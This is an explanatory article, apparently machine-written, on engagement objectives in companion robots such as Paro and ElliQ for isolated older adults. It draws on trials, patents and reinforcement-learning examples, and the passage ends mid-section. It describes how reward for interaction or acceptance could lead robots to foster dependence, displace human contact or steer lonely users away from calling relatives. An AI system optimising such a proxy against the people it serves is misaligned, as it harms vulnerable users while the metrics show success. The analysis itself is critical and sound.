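# Engagement goals in companion robots for isolated older adults, and their side effects

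## Companion robots, loneliness and what engagement means

A companion robot is a physical device built to interact socially with a person, as a pet, a talking partner or both. Public agencies, care homes and families buy these robots for older people, mostly in the hope of easing loneliness. Some adapt to their users by repeating whatever kept a person stroking, talking or answering. Others do not learn, but their makers use data on usage to revise later versions. In both cases, somebody has to decide what counts as success. The amount of interaction is the easiest thing to measure, but more interaction may not be good for a lonely older person.

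### The robots and who pays for them

The oldest well-known example is Paro, a Japanese robot baby seal, which Fortune's *New York is turning into Japan by giving robots to old people* (2022) dates to 2004. Simpler robot cats and dogs serve much the same purpose with less machinery. Other companion robots are talking tabletop devices without fur or limbs. The best known in the United States is Intuition Robotics' ElliQ, which looks like a small table lamp with a head that swivels and lights up, and which starts conversations without waiting for the user to speak. South Korea has Hyodol, a talking doll in the shape of a child. Humanoids such as Pepper and Nao are found mainly in laboratories and public places. O'Brien (2026), in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, describes humanoids as still far from useful in most homes, and dangerous to a frail person if the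 robots trip and fall.

O'Brien also describes the work of Momotaz Begum, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, whose laboratory asked older adults in memory care units what kind of robot they would like at home. Many preferred something like a pet. The laboratory nevertheless put a wheeled machine with a screen into the home of a man with dementia, to prompt him to eat, drink and exercise. It did so because Begum believes a caregiver does far more than keep someone company, which is the job companion robots do.

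In the United States, public money pays for many companion robots. New York's Office for the Aging announced in 2022 that it would give robots to more than 800 people, and by September 2023, according to Fortune (2023), over 300 had received an ElliQ. The office already ran friendly-visitor schemes and phone trees and had handed out robot pets. In March 2026, Washington became the first state to reimburse ElliQ in full through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, with no cap on the number of eligible recipients. Pluribus News' *As America’s population ages, states are looking to AI* lists Wisconsin, Florida and New York among the states that supply ElliQ to selected groups. In all these schemes, public agencies buy the robots for other people to use, and officials who don't see them in use have to judge them largely from figures.

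### Loneliness and social isolation

Loneliness is distress at having fewer or poorer relationships than one wants. Social isolation is having few contacts with other people, whether or not that causes distress. WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) makes the same distinction and estimates that loneliness affects about one in six people worldwide, and social isolation up to one in three older adults.

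Older adults can be isolated without being lonely, like a widower who lives alone, sees a neighbour on Thursdays and is content with that. They can also be lonely in company, like a woman who eats every evening with her son's family but feels that nobody at the table talks to her. In quantitative studies, isolation and loneliness correlate only weakly to moderately, according to *Gendered associations of situational and dispositional factors with exclusion from social relations*, a 2025 paper on older adults.

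*I Am Not Lonely; I Am Just No Longer Needed*, a 2026 paper on older men in Lisbon, also distinguishes three forms of loneliness: lacking a social circle to belong to, lacking one close attachment, and a deeper sense of emptiness or separateness. A talking robot might provide a little of what a lost confidant gave but do nothing for a man who misses being needed.

The distinction between loneliness and isolation matters for judging robots because a robot is not a human contact. It can ease loneliness directly, but it can reduce isolation only by connecting someone with other people, for instance by calling a relative. A study that measures only loneliness could record an improvement in someone who now sees fewer people, so researchers use separate scales for feelings of loneliness and for social contact.

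### Engagement and how people count it

In the sense that matters for these deployments, engagement is how much a person interacts with a robot, counted in interactions, minutes and days of use. Researchers use the word more loosely. *Engagement in Human-Agent Interaction* (Oertel, Castellano and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 169 papers and found that most either left engagement undefined or defined it vaguely. Some researchers treat it as a state that a person is in or out of, while others treat it as a process of starting, maintaining and ending a connection. Some mean involvement with the robot, and others mean involvement with a task that the robot helps with. Oertel and colleagues write that the machines share the goal of having users continue to interact with them.

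Laboratory studies often measure engagement over seconds. Software estimates it from gaze, head position or posture, or human raters score video clips of 5 to 30 seconds, and participants may fill in a questionnaire afterwards. Researchers can't do this in thousands of homes, so home deployments rely on the device's own log.

Interaction counts from such logs are hard to compare. Intuition Robotics' *In the news* reports more than 30 interactions a day for ElliQ users in New York. A pilot in two Washington counties averaged 60, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ*. For a robot that speaks first, the count depends heavily on whether it includes unanswered greetings or one-word replies.

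Sorting interactions by purpose is of limited help in identifying the useful ones. In New York, Intuition Robotics classed 75% of interactions as related to social, physical or mental well-being. In Washington, it reported 145 health-related and 130 wellness-related activities per participant per year. At 60 interactions a day, or about 21,900 a year, those 275 activities would be little more than 1% of the total if each were a single interaction. An exercise session surely contains many exchanges, which explains part of the gap, but a category that covers three quarters of all interactions is too broad to separate useful contact from mere contact.

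### How a robot learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is a method by which a machine learns, by trial and error, the actions that earn the most reward. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, set out the standard scheme. At each step the robot has a description of its situation, the state: it is three in the afternoon, say, and the person is sitting in silence. It takes an action, such as telling a story, suggesting a phone call or keeping quiet. A number comes back, which is the reward, and the situation changes. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and to learn is to change the policy so that the total reward goes up. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total takes the form

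$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where $R$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward counts. Near 1, an action that achieves nothing today can still score well if it brings the person back tomorrow.

The most common algorithm in social robotics, Q-learning, estimates the value of each action in each state and moves that estimate part of the way towards every new result. Suppose that the reward is minutes of interaction, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0, and estimates start at zero and move halfway each time. A story keeps the person interacting with the robot for 20 minutes, while a suggestion that she ring her daughter takes 2 minutes before she is on the phone. After two tries of each, the estimate is 15 for the story and 1.5 for the phone call. From then on the robot will mostly tell stories,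 because the reward doesn't count the time she spends talking to her daughter.

Akalin and Loutfi call the design of the reward perhaps the most crucial step. The most direct source of reward is an explicit rating. In one experiment, people pressed buttons worth plus or minus one to teach a robot which style of speech they preferred. In another, they caressed a Sony robot dog to approve of its actions and tapped it to disapprove. Such ratings are clear, but people give fewer of them as they grow bored or tired, and they praise more than they punish.

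Designers can instead use signals that the person gives off anyway. A robot called Reeti adjusted its mix of jokes, grimaces and noises to the listener, with laughter and smiles as its reward. In a storytelling experiment, the same model of robot was rewarded according to the change in the listener's engagement, which software estimated from body movement. Such signals are noisy, and their quality depends on the software that recognises them. They can also serve goals other than more interaction. Another robot, Robovie II, adjusted its distance, eye contact and timing to reduce signs of discomfort.

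Designers can also reward a robot for the user's performance at a task. One robot that coached people through exercises learned from the number they completed, with an allowance for fatigue. Another, which guided older people with dementia through making tea, earned reward when the person stayed focused and completed the activity. That reward ends when the tea is made, whereas a reward for engagement has no natural endpoint. Mixed rewards are also common. For example, a language tutor for young children learned from a weighted sum of the child's engagement and progress.

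Akalin and Loutfi also describe robots with simulated needs, which earn reward by keeping those needs satisfied. A robot called Brian reminded people to eat, take a walk or take their medication. When a person said no, the need stayed unsatisfied and the robot tried again. That persistence may be welcome for medication, but it would be less welcome if the robot had a simulated need for company.

Most of this work took place in controlled laboratories, where researchers could step in, and Akalin and Loutfi observe that safety constraints on the learning seem to get little attention as a result. When a companion robot is used in the home of an older adult who lives alone, no researcher is there to intervene.

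### Why engagement is a proxy

A proxy is an easily measured quantity that people use in place of what they care about. There is a sound reason to use engagement as a proxy, since an unused robot helps nobody and a sharp drop in use in the first weeks usually means that the person finds the robot useless or irritating. Oertel and colleagues note that engagement can be a sign of how good an interaction is.

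Heavier use is harder to interpret. Two women might each talk to a robot 40 times a day. The first takes her pills on time because of it, plays a word game after lunch, and has begun to ring her sister at the robot's suggestion. The second has stopped going to her card club and asks the robot the same anxious question through the evening because an answer calms her for ten minutes. The robot has helped the first woman and made the second dependent on it, yet their usage logs can be identical. A fall in use is just as ambiguous, since the cause may be boredom, a hospital stay or a new friend.

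A proxy like this is fairly harmless while people only monitor it. Once a machine or a company tries to raise it, adding interaction without adding benefit counts as success, and people can't tell from the number alone when that starts to happen.

### Where an engagement objective can sit

An engagement objective is a goal, set by designers or learned by the machine, that defines success as more interaction. The most obvious kind is in the robot's learning algorithm. Reeti, for example, is rewarded for holding a listener's attention. Paro comes close, since it repeats behaviour that led people to stroke it. This kind of objective operates within a single home, over minutes or weeks, and an engineer can find it by reading the reward function.

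The designers can also be the ones pursuing engagement. Between versions, a company decides how often the robot speaks up, how it words a greeting and which features to add, and it can keep whatever raises usage across all its customers. Fierce Healthcare reports that Intuition Robotics rolled out large language models in ElliQ "to drive more engagement". A robot that runs on fixed rules and learns nothing in the home could still become more insistent every year through such updates. The company's reasons for changing ElliQ's system for choosing what to propose are separate from how that system works.

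The contract or sales pitch is a third place where engagement can become a goal. Intuition Robotics' *Helping your clients stay healthy at home with ElliQ* (2026), a brochure for Washington's case managers, lists "+45 unique interactions per day" under the heading of impact, next to figures on loneliness and quality of life. A seller whose renewals depend on such a number has a reason to raise it, whatever the engineers intended. Buyers could ask for a different measure. Dor Skuler, the company's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that winning over health plans meant showing a return on investment, and gave one more year of independent living as an example of what would make the robot worthwhile. An extra year of independent living is closer to an outcome than a count of interactions is, but it can save a state money without making the person less lonely.

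A limit in one of these places does not apply to the others. An auditor who finds no engagement term in the code still does not know what targets the product team has or what is in the contract.

### Dependence, displacement and over-engagement

A person is dependent on a robot when they rely on it so much that they become distressed or cope less well without it. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) use "dependence" only for practical reliance, which can let skills such as cooking decay, and call emotional reliance "attachment". People rely on spectacles without harm, so whether reliance on a robot is harmful depends on what happens when the robot breaks or the scheme that paid for it ends.

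Displacement occurs when a robot replaces some of an older person's human contact. The older person may come to prefer the robot. Relatives may also feel less need to check in because the robot is there, an example given by the ethics experts whom Abbo and colleagues consulted. The relatives' withdrawal would not appear in a usage log, except perhaps as a rise in use. A robot can also increase human contact by setting up a video call or giving visitors something to talk about.

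Over-engagement means using the robot more than is good for the person. No fixed number of minutes defines it. Three hours a day may suit someone who is housebound and sleeps badly, while one hour may be too much for a man who used to spend that hour at the café.

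## Paro, the robot seal that learns from stroking

Paro has a very simple engagement objective, which is to be stroked. Takanori Shibata began work on the robot in 1993 at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). AIST's *PARO, the Neurological Therapeutic Medical Robot* reports that 4,000 are in use in more than 30 countries. Researchers have used Paro more often than any other robot pet in studies of people with dementia, so we can compare what its software pursues with what people get from it.

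### How the seal learns

Paro's designers describe the robot in *Effects of Robot-Assisted Activity for Elderly People and Nurses* (Wada, Shibata and colleagues, 2004). Sensors under its white fur detect touch, light, sound and posture, and eight motors move its eyelids, eyes, neck and flippers. It weighs about as much as a newborn baby. It cannot crawl or talk, but it makes the cries of a baby harp seal.

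Paro reacts to sudden events, for instance by turning its head towards a loud noise, and follows a daily rhythm that makes it sleepy at certain hours. It also has internal states, which are numbers named after emotions. These numbers change when someone handles the seal, fade with time, and determine which poses it adopts and how fast it moves. The software adjusts the mix of movements to gain attention, and people find the result hard to predict.

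Paro also has a long-term memory that works by reinforcement learning. The software gives stroking a positive value and beating a negative one, and attaches that value to whatever the seal was doing at the time. Paro becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to stroking and less likely to repeat those that led to beating, so its behavior gradually comes to suit its owner.

Wada and colleagues give no numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. A stroke counts as +1, a blow as −1 and no response as 0. As in the example of the story and the phone call, each action's estimate starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each new score. A woman has the seal on her lap. It flaps its flippers and she does nothing, so the estimate for flapping stays at 0. It raises its head and cries, and she strokes it, which raises the estimate for that action to 0.5. It does this again and she strokes it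 again, which raises the estimate to 0.75. Then it flaps its flippers and knocks her teacup, and she slaps it, which lowers the estimate for flapping to −0.5. Finally it closes its eyes, and she takes her hand away to let it sleep, so the estimate for closing its eyes stays at 0. From then on, the seal will mostly raise its head and cry.

Like a usage log, that sequence doesn't record whether the woman feels better. The seal earned no reward for closing its eyes, the one action that let her put it down. In this simple version, the twentieth stroke counts for as much as the first, which makes the reward an engagement objective, though a small one. A stroke carries more information than a minute in a usage log, because people seldom stroke something that annoys them. If she left the seal on her lap for an hour while she watched television, it would earn no reward.

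Paro was designed partly to keep people interested. BBVA OpenMind's *Life Innovation with Therapeutic Robot, Paro*, a 2011 account of the project, explains that the seal's artificial intelligence lets users get to know its behaviour, which stops them from losing interest and helps them build a relationship with it.

Most limits on this objective lie outside the learning rule. The seal can do only a few things. It can't speak, so it can't ask a user to stay or complain that she was away, but it also can't suggest that she ring her daughter. It can't follow her out of the room. Its daily rhythm makes it sleepy whether or not anybody is stroking it. In a care home, staff usually bring it in and take it away. Where several residents share one seal, all their strokes and slaps presumably go into the same memory, so it can hardly adapt to any one of them.

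According to AIST, Paro does not act upset when a person with dementia hits it, because a negative reaction might cause a crisis, but it does recoil when hit by a person with a developmental disorder. The designers evidently gave up some realism to protect people with dementia from distress. As a result, those people miss a cue that a live animal would give, and the seal appears to accept whatever they do. AIST describes only the outward reaction, so it is unclear whether a blow still makes Paro less likely to repeat its previous action.

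### Loneliness in Auckland, mood in Queensland

The designers' early study had no comparison group. Wada and colleagues brought Paro to a Japanese day centre for five weeks, and 23 women aged 73 to 93 took part. The 12 who gave mood ratings picked happier faces after a session than before it. Stress among the nurses fell because the women needed less supervision while they had the seal. The women had rated themselves as barely lonely at the start, so Paro had little loneliness to relieve.

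Randomised controlled trials, which assign people by chance to the robot or to a comparison condition, are a better guide. The trial most relevant to loneliness is reported in *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot* (Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues, 2013). The researchers recruited 40 residents of a care facility in Auckland. One group spent an hour with Paro twice a week for 12 weeks, while the other went to the facility's normal activities. Loneliness fell significantly in the Paro group compared with the control group. The researchers also observed residents with the seal and with the facility's own dog. Residents talked to and touched the seal more than the dog, and more of them joined in conversations about the seal than about the dog.

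That is encouraging, but the trial was small, and the Paro group got a novelty and something to discuss with the other residents as well as a robot. *How do "robopets" impact the health and well-being of residents*, a 2019 review, pooled the trial with one of Sony's robot dog Aibo and found that the combined effect on loneliness was not statistically significant.

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger trial of 415 residents with dementia in 28 facilities in Queensland, Australia. The researchers randomised whole facilities rather than individuals, so that residents in one group would not come across another group's activity. Nine facilities had Paro, nine had usual care, and ten had the same seal with its robotic features switched off, to isolate the effect of those features. Three times a week for ten weeks,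 a research assistant handed over the seal with a short scripted introduction, left the resident to do as they liked with it, and came back after 15 minutes. Other assistants, who did not know about the other groups, coded videos of the residents for engagement, mood and agitation, but the trial did not measure loneliness.

Compared with usual care, Paro increased signs of pleasure over the ten weeks, but by only 0.20 standard deviations. Agitation seen on video also fell, by 0.12 standard deviations. A separate agitation questionnaire for care staff showed no difference between the groups, though many staff left it incomplete.

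In the first and fifth weeks, residents with Paro showed more anger than those in usual care. Moyle and colleagues reviewed the videos and found that a few residents accounted for the difference. Some were annoyed that Paro had interrupted them, some that other residents kept handling it, and some that the assistant had taken it away, but they were not angry at the seal itself. Three years earlier, Shibata and Coughlin (2014) had written in *Trends of Robot Therapy with Neurological Therapeutic Seal Robot, PARO* that the robot has "no negative side effects". The anger was slight and brief, but it shows why a trial has to look for harm before anyone can rule it out.

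### What a switched-off seal can do

The switched-off seal shows that much of the benefit comes from having something soft and heavy to hold. Both versions reduced the time residents spent with a blank expression by almost the same amount, with effect sizes of 0.18 for the working seal and 0.20 for the switched-off one. Over the ten weeks, the two seals did not differ significantly on pleasure, agitation or any other measure of mood. Residents engaged more with the working seal, looking at it more (effect size 0.61) and speaking to it a little more (0.29).

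In week 1, the working seal gave residents clearly more pleasure than the inert one, with an effect size of 0.59, but by week 5 the difference was no longer significant. Residents looked at both seals less as time went on, but the working seal kept its advantage in holding their gaze, with an effect size of 0.59 in week 1 and 0.68 in week 10. A designer who had only the engagement figures would conclude that the robotics were still worthwhile in week 10, even though the working seal had lost its clear advantage in pleasure.

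*Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics*, a 2023 review, describes a smaller comparison with a similar result for speech. Thirty residents, most with mild or moderate dementia, talked more to Paro than others did to a stuffed lion, but contact with staff increased in both groups.

Switching Paro off removes its movement, sounds and learning together, so the Queensland result can't isolate the effect of the learning rule. Researchers would need to test a seal that moves and cries but does not adapt. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Later Life (RoSELL)*, registered in 2025, comes closer to separating these elements. It uses Lovot, a wheeled robot that approaches people for affection. One group gets the robot in an active mode that starts interactions, another in a quiet mode that responds only to touch, and a third gets no robot. The researchers will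 measure loneliness in all three groups.

Later reviews report more evidence on other problems than on loneliness. *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, a 2023 systematic review, found 13 Paro studies on reducing problems such as anxiety or agitation, but only two that reported an effect on loneliness. *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health* (Hung, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites Rashid and colleagues' 2023 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of trials) as evidence that Paro reduces dementia symptoms, pain, anxiety, depression and medication use. These effects are worthwhile, but residents who are calmer and take less medication may still be just as lonely.

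### Session limits as a dose

In most of these trials, staff or researchers decided how long people spent with the seal, so Paro could not extend a session by getting better at prompting people to stroke it. The time allowed varied greatly.

| Trial | Scheduled time with Paro | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Moyle and colleagues | 15 minutes, three times a week for 10 weeks: 7.5 hours | One resident, no facilitator |
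| Robinson and colleagues | An hour, twice a week for 12 weeks: 24 hours | Group sessions |
| Inoue and colleagues | An hour, once or three times a week for a month: about 4 or 13 hours | One seal for four or five residents, little help from staff |
| Chen and colleagues | Day and night for 8 weeks: up to 1,344 hours | One seal for each resident |

*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) directly compared one session a week with three in Japanese group homes for people with dementia. Staff put the seal on a table in the common room, told residents it was there and invited them to play with it, then intervened only if somebody monopolised it. The analysis covered 85 people. The burden that care workers reported fell 3.29 points more with three sessions a week than with one. The severity of residents' symptoms also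 fell 1.98 points more, but that difference could have arisen by chance (p = 0.068).

The pandemic ended the trial early, well short of the 147 participants planned. The group with three sessions had milder symptoms from the start, and the care workers who scored the burden knew how often the sessions took place. Shibata, a co-author, is technical director of the company Intelligent System, though he took no part in choosing sites or in collecting or analysing data. Even at face value, the result covers only one to three hours a week and does not establish when more time with the seal stops helping.

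Chen, Moyle and Jones went far beyond that range in *The Impact of a Paro Intervention on Depression and Well-Being* (2019). They observed 20 depressed residents of care facilities in Taiwan for eight weeks without a Paro, then gave each resident one to keep around the clock. *Increasing efficiency and well-being* lists work by Chen and colleagues, alongside Robinson's trial, as finding less loneliness. The 2019 study had no separate control group, so the extra attention from researchers could explain some of the change.

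Many practitioners believe that Paro works best in scheduled sessions with a trained person present. AIST says the robot needs a professional handler to be most effective, and Denmark licenses care staff to use it after a one-day course. The trials support this only indirectly. Liang, Piroth and colleagues (2017), in *A Pilot Randomized Trial of a Companion Robot for People With Dementia*, ran group sessions at two day centres in Auckland, where researchers passed the seal around and showed people how to stroke it. Participants smiled more and talked more to staff than the control group did. The same people had a Paro at home for six weeks, to use however they and their caregivers liked, and their symptoms did not improve significantly. But smiles during a session are easier to produce than a lasting change in symptoms, and with 30 pairs of patients and caregivers, the trial could reliably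 detect only very large effects.

Some evidence suggests that Paro can also help without a facilitator. In a Japanese care house, researchers left Paro running in a public area for more than nine hours a day, and BBVA OpenMind reports that residents interacted more with one another. Inoue and colleagues' trial had no group with a facilitator, so it can't show whether one would have done better. Facilitated sessions are probably the safer choice, mainly because somebody is there to notice if a resident becomes upset or won't let go of the seal.

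Limits on Paro's use also depend on people keeping to them. Hung and colleagues always had staff or researchers present during their Paro sessions in Canadian care homes. When they came back for a robot they had left behind after the project, they found that staff had placed it with residents unsupervised, though nobody had come to harm.

### Does the comfort depend on a false belief?

Another objection to Paro applies even if every session is short. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002) that people can benefit much from a robot pet only if they delude themselves about what it is. He thinks that people have a weak duty to see the world accurately, and that makers do wrong when they encourage the delusion. *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), which he wrote with Linda Sparrow, applies the argument to the care of older people. They wrote that people want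 others to actually care about them, and that a convincing imitation doesn't satisfy that want, however pleasant it feels.

Sherry Turkle, an MIT researcher who studies people's relationships with technology, came to a similar view from fieldwork. Her essay *The Flight from Conversation* (2012) describes an older woman in a care facility who talked to a robot seal about the loss of her child. The seal seemed to look into her eyes and follow what she said, and it comforted her. Turkle found the scene haunting because the robot had no experience of human life and could not understand anything the woman told it.

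Paro's design gives its critics some support. BBVA OpenMind says that robots of this kind act in ways that "make it seem that they have hearts and feelings". The designers also built a robot cat, but people complained that it was not like a real one. The seal scored better because few of them knew enough about seals to make the same complaint. The learning rule may add to the impression that the seal has feelings, because if a woman strokes it whenever it seems affectionate, the software will repeat the movements that look most like affection to her.

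Defenders of Paro reply that many users know it is a machine, and that comfort may not depend on believing otherwise. People cry over fictional characters in films, and a child can love a teddy bear without thinking that it loves her back. Sparrow could answer that someone who would say "it's a robot" if asked may still feel loved while it is on her lap. The disagreement is then about whether that feeling is a mistake or a kind of play.

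Observations of users support the first reply for some people. Two participants in Liang's study said that Paro was "just a toy" and that they would prefer real animals. Others called it a good boy and very clever, but people also say such things to cars, so these remarks don't show what they believed. A caregiver said that Paro gave the woman she looked after something to care for and love. The woman took comfort from caring for the seal rather than from believing that it cared for her, although she may still have believed that it needed her.

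Staff in one of the Canadian homes had left out a Mandarin-speaking resident because they assumed she wouldn't benefit, but Hung and colleagues invited her to pet the seal. She hugged and kissed it, then told it about her white cat and how much she missed her family. Paro seems to have reminded her of real attachments. The same could be true of the woman in Turkle's essay, but we can't tell from either account which interpretation is right.

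The Queensland trial offers some support for the second reply. A motionless seal reduced blank expressions as much as a responsive one, so at least part of the effect doesn't depend on an imitation of caring. But most residents in the trial had severe cognitive impairment, and some may have thought the motionless seal was a real animal. The researchers did not ask them what they thought it was. Hung and colleagues suggest that people with dementia may need reminding that the robot is a machine, but those with poor memory may forget the reminder within minutes. The deception objection is therefore strongest for people with advanced dementia, who were the subjects of much of the research supporting Paro, and weaker for someone of sound mind who bought the seal and read its manual.

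### From care homes to people living alone

That woman more closely resembles the isolated older adults for whom agencies buy companion robots, but the trials provide little evidence about people like her. Liang and colleagues noted in 2017 that nobody had yet systematically studied Paro in people's homes, and everyone in their study had a caregiver. Yet BBVA OpenMind had reported by 2011 that individuals made up nearly 70% of Paro's users in Japan.

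Some findings probably carry over to people who live alone. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a 2023 review, describes an analysis in which people with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more from Paro. Liang and colleagues also found better responses among the less impaired, a group likely to include people who live alone. The pleasure of holding something warm and soft also shouldn't depend on where a person lives.

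The safeguards carry over less well to private homes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, point out that these homes have no staff, often long gaps between visits, and very little technical help. Nobody takes the seal away after 15 minutes or an hour. The seal also learns from only one owner, so its behaviour can adapt to her more closely than it could to a dozen residents. This is unlikely to do much harm because Paro has so few actions, but its learning rule has no limit to replace the one that staff provided.

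The loneliness result is the hardest to apply to people who live alone. Residents in Auckland talked to one another about the seal, and that may have been what made them less lonely. Someone who lives alone has only the seal to talk to, unless a neighbour or grandchild visits and asks about it.

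## ElliQ, the robot that starts the conversation

ElliQ starts conversations without being prompted. When a woman walks into her kitchen in the morning, the robot can turn its head towards her, light up and ask how she slept. Intuition Robotics showed ElliQ at London's Design Museum in 2017 and began selling it in 2022. In *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024) describe a character designed for Americans aged 65 to 100 that offers conversation, music, video calls, games and health reminders. They found that it suits people who live alone and don't think of themselves as socially active. Dor Skuler, the chief executive of Intuition Robotics, co-authored the paper.

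A robot that speaks first needs rules for when to interrupt someone and what to propose. If those rules include an engagement objective, it could have larger effects than Paro's, because ElliQ can start an interaction while Paro mostly has to wait to be touched. ElliQ can also suggest that a user call her daughter. Whether it does so or keeps her talking to it depends on how its designers define success in its software.

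### How ElliQ decides to speak

ElliQ's software first uses a camera and a microphone to detect who is in the room and what they are doing. According to Broadbent and colleagues, the algorithm also considers the time of day, the user's habits and preferences, and the sentiment of what the user says. *Method for Personalized Social Robot Interaction*, the company's 2019 patent application, gives examples of what a robot might detect, such as that someone has watched television for 12 hours during the day or has been the only person in the flat for more than three days. The robot can also check the user's calendar to avoid suggesting a workout to someone who is meeting a friend in 15 minutes.

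The software then estimates whether this is a good moment. Skuler told Wessling (2025), in *Emotional intelligence is ElliQ's core strength, says Intuition Robotics*, that it combines many signals into a confidence score, which determines how intrusive the robot will be. At the most intrusive level, ElliQ turns to the user and starts talking. At a lower level, it shows something on its screen or switches on a light.

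The company has not published the thresholds, so the scores in this example are invented. A man sits down with his coffee at nine, and the radio is off. The score is 0.9, and ElliQ says good morning. At eleven he is on the phone, the score drops to 0.1, and the robot stays dark. At three he is reading, the score is 0.5, and ElliQ silently shows a quiz on its screen, which is far easier to ignore than a voice. The situation also affects which topics ElliQ may raise. For example, Intuition Robotics says ElliQ takes into account whether guests are present before it mentions health.

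ElliQ learns from how the user responds to its actions, but a response can be hard to interpret. A man who answers "not now" when ElliQ suggests a walk may have a sore knee, dislike the rain or be tired of suggestions. *System and Method Thereof for Automatically Updating a Decision-Making Model* (US2021240777A1), the company's patent by Amir, Mendelsohn and colleagues, describes a robot that can ask a follow-up question. The robot performs an action and records the user's state, the surroundings and the first response. It then decides whether a second response would be useful, composes a question and picks the best time to ask it. The answer updates the model that chooses the robot's actions.

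Justia's *Patents by Inventor Roy Amir* dates that application to February 2021, and the US patent office later granted it as patent 11,907,298. The office has issued a final rejection of a follow-on application, partly because a person could carry out the same steps mentally. According to the examiner's decision, which appears in Prosecution Insights' *System and Method Thereof for Automatically Updating a Decision-Making Model*, the company argued that updating the model means altering its algorithm, coefficients or structure, which goes beyond storing a log. A user's refusal of one suggestion could therefore change what the robot proposes later.

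With each follow-up question, the robot also starts another interaction. Zweig, Amir and colleagues (2019), in *System and Method for Customizing a User Model of a Device*, recognise that questions interrupt people, and they want the robot to ask as few as it can. It should prefer "what are your hobbies?" to "do you like sports?", because one answer to the broader question fills several gaps in its knowledge of the user. They suggest asking at the hours when the user has responded most positively in the past. But a widow may respond most warmly at nine in the evening because that is when she misses her husband, and the robot would learn to speak to her then. This might comfort her, but it might also take up the time when she used to ring a friend.

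### What the software may count as success

Intuition Robotics has not published the exact reward ElliQ learns from. Its patent applications describe several candidates, which would lead to different behaviour in a lonely person's home. Companies can apply to patent ideas they never use, so ElliQ may not use any of these candidates.

One candidate is acceptance. Amir, Mendelsohn and colleagues, in *Techniques for Conducting Exploration and Exploitation Strategy of an Input/Output Device*, describe a digital assistant that chooses among several plans for a user. The claims, which an examiner quotes in Prosecution Insights' *Techniques for Conducting Exploration and Exploitation Strategy of an Input/Output Device*, give each plan $p$ an expected reward, and one of them defines it as the probability that the user will accept the plan:

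$$\hat r(p) = P(\text{user accepts } p \mid \text{history, current state})$$

The assistant also calculates an exploration score $E$ from the user's past rejections, how receptive the user is, and the confidence level of its estimates. It performs the plan with the highest expected reward unless $E$ reaches a threshold, in which case it tries a lower-ranked plan. This lets it discover preferences it would otherwise miss.

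Suppose a woman's estimated chance of accepting a suggestion is 0.9 for jazz, 0.6 for a word game and 0.2 for a call to her sister. The robot usually suggests jazz. Occasionally it suggests the call, and if she declines again, her history of rejections grows.

A reward for minutes of interaction would favour a long story over a phone call to someone else, but this reward for acceptance scores them equally if she is equally likely to say yes to both. The robot therefore gains nothing by dragging out a conversation, but it does gain by proposing things that are easy to accept. A lonely person may find ringing someone after months of silence one of the hardest proposals to accept, in which case the robot would learn to offer her music instead. The patent office issued a final rejection of this application as well, which doesn't settle whether the company uses the method.

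The 2019 application describes a different candidate, in which the robot works towards goals that the user or a caregiver can set. A goal might be five physical activities a day, and others can concern mental health, friendships or family. Each goal has a score from zero to five, where five means achieved. When a goal is unmet, the robot performs the plan with the highest priority, observes the response and updates the score. When the user has met every goal, the method gives the robot nothing to propose. That would make this a bounded objective, one that stops rewarding interaction past a limit.

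The limit is useful only to the extent that the robot's plans serve its goals. A plan's priority can depend on the user's preferences, or on data from similar users, such as people of a certain age in a certain state who enjoy jazz in the evening. The application's main claim requires an unmet goal before the robot acts, but doesn't require the action to serve that goal. Under this claim, a robot could detect that a woman has not spoken to anyone for two days and respond by playing her jazz. A narrower claim requires the action to serve the unmet goal.

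The same application also describes an "influence score", the likelihood that an action will move the user from a worse state to a better one. For instance, the robot could detect loneliness by checking whether the user has been alone in the house for more than 24 hours and has not talked on the phone for more than 12 hours of the day. After acting, it uses its sensors to check the user's new state and adjusts that action's score. Of the candidates, this comes closest to rewarding what people care about. If only a visit or a phone call counts as improvement, the robot can't earn its reward by talking more.

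But those two signs indicate social isolation, despite the label, so they would miss anyone who is lonely in company. The inventors also allow for states such as sadness, which software would infer from a person's appearance and behaviour. In one of their examples, the robot plays music to a sad user and then detects an improvement. A robot that learned from such results could become very good at cheering users up briefly, even if they still had nobody to talk to.

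### Rules from experts and settings from the company

The fullest public description of ElliQ's learning is several years old. Demaitre (2020), in *Intuition Robotics raises $36M for cognitive agents for seniors, smart vehicles*, reports that the company combined "hierarchical reinforcement learning" with policies written by human experts. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits a decision into levels. The upper level might choose an aim, such as getting the user to move more, while the lower level chooses whether to raise it with a joke, a fact or a direct suggestion. The software can then learn which approach works for a person without trying every combination.

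The experts' policies limit what the learning can do. In Skuler's example, ElliQ may suggest a run only in the first interaction of the day and before ten in the morning. Within such limits, he explained, the agent uses states, goals and "the probability of success" to pick the plan that best fits the user at that moment. A dashboard shows developers the activities under consideration and the probability attached to each. Skuler did not define success, which could mean that the user agreed to the run, went on it, or kept talking.

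A written rule such as "no more than six spoken prompts a day" can limit engagement whatever the learning algorithm rewards. But the company's staff write these rules and can revise them.

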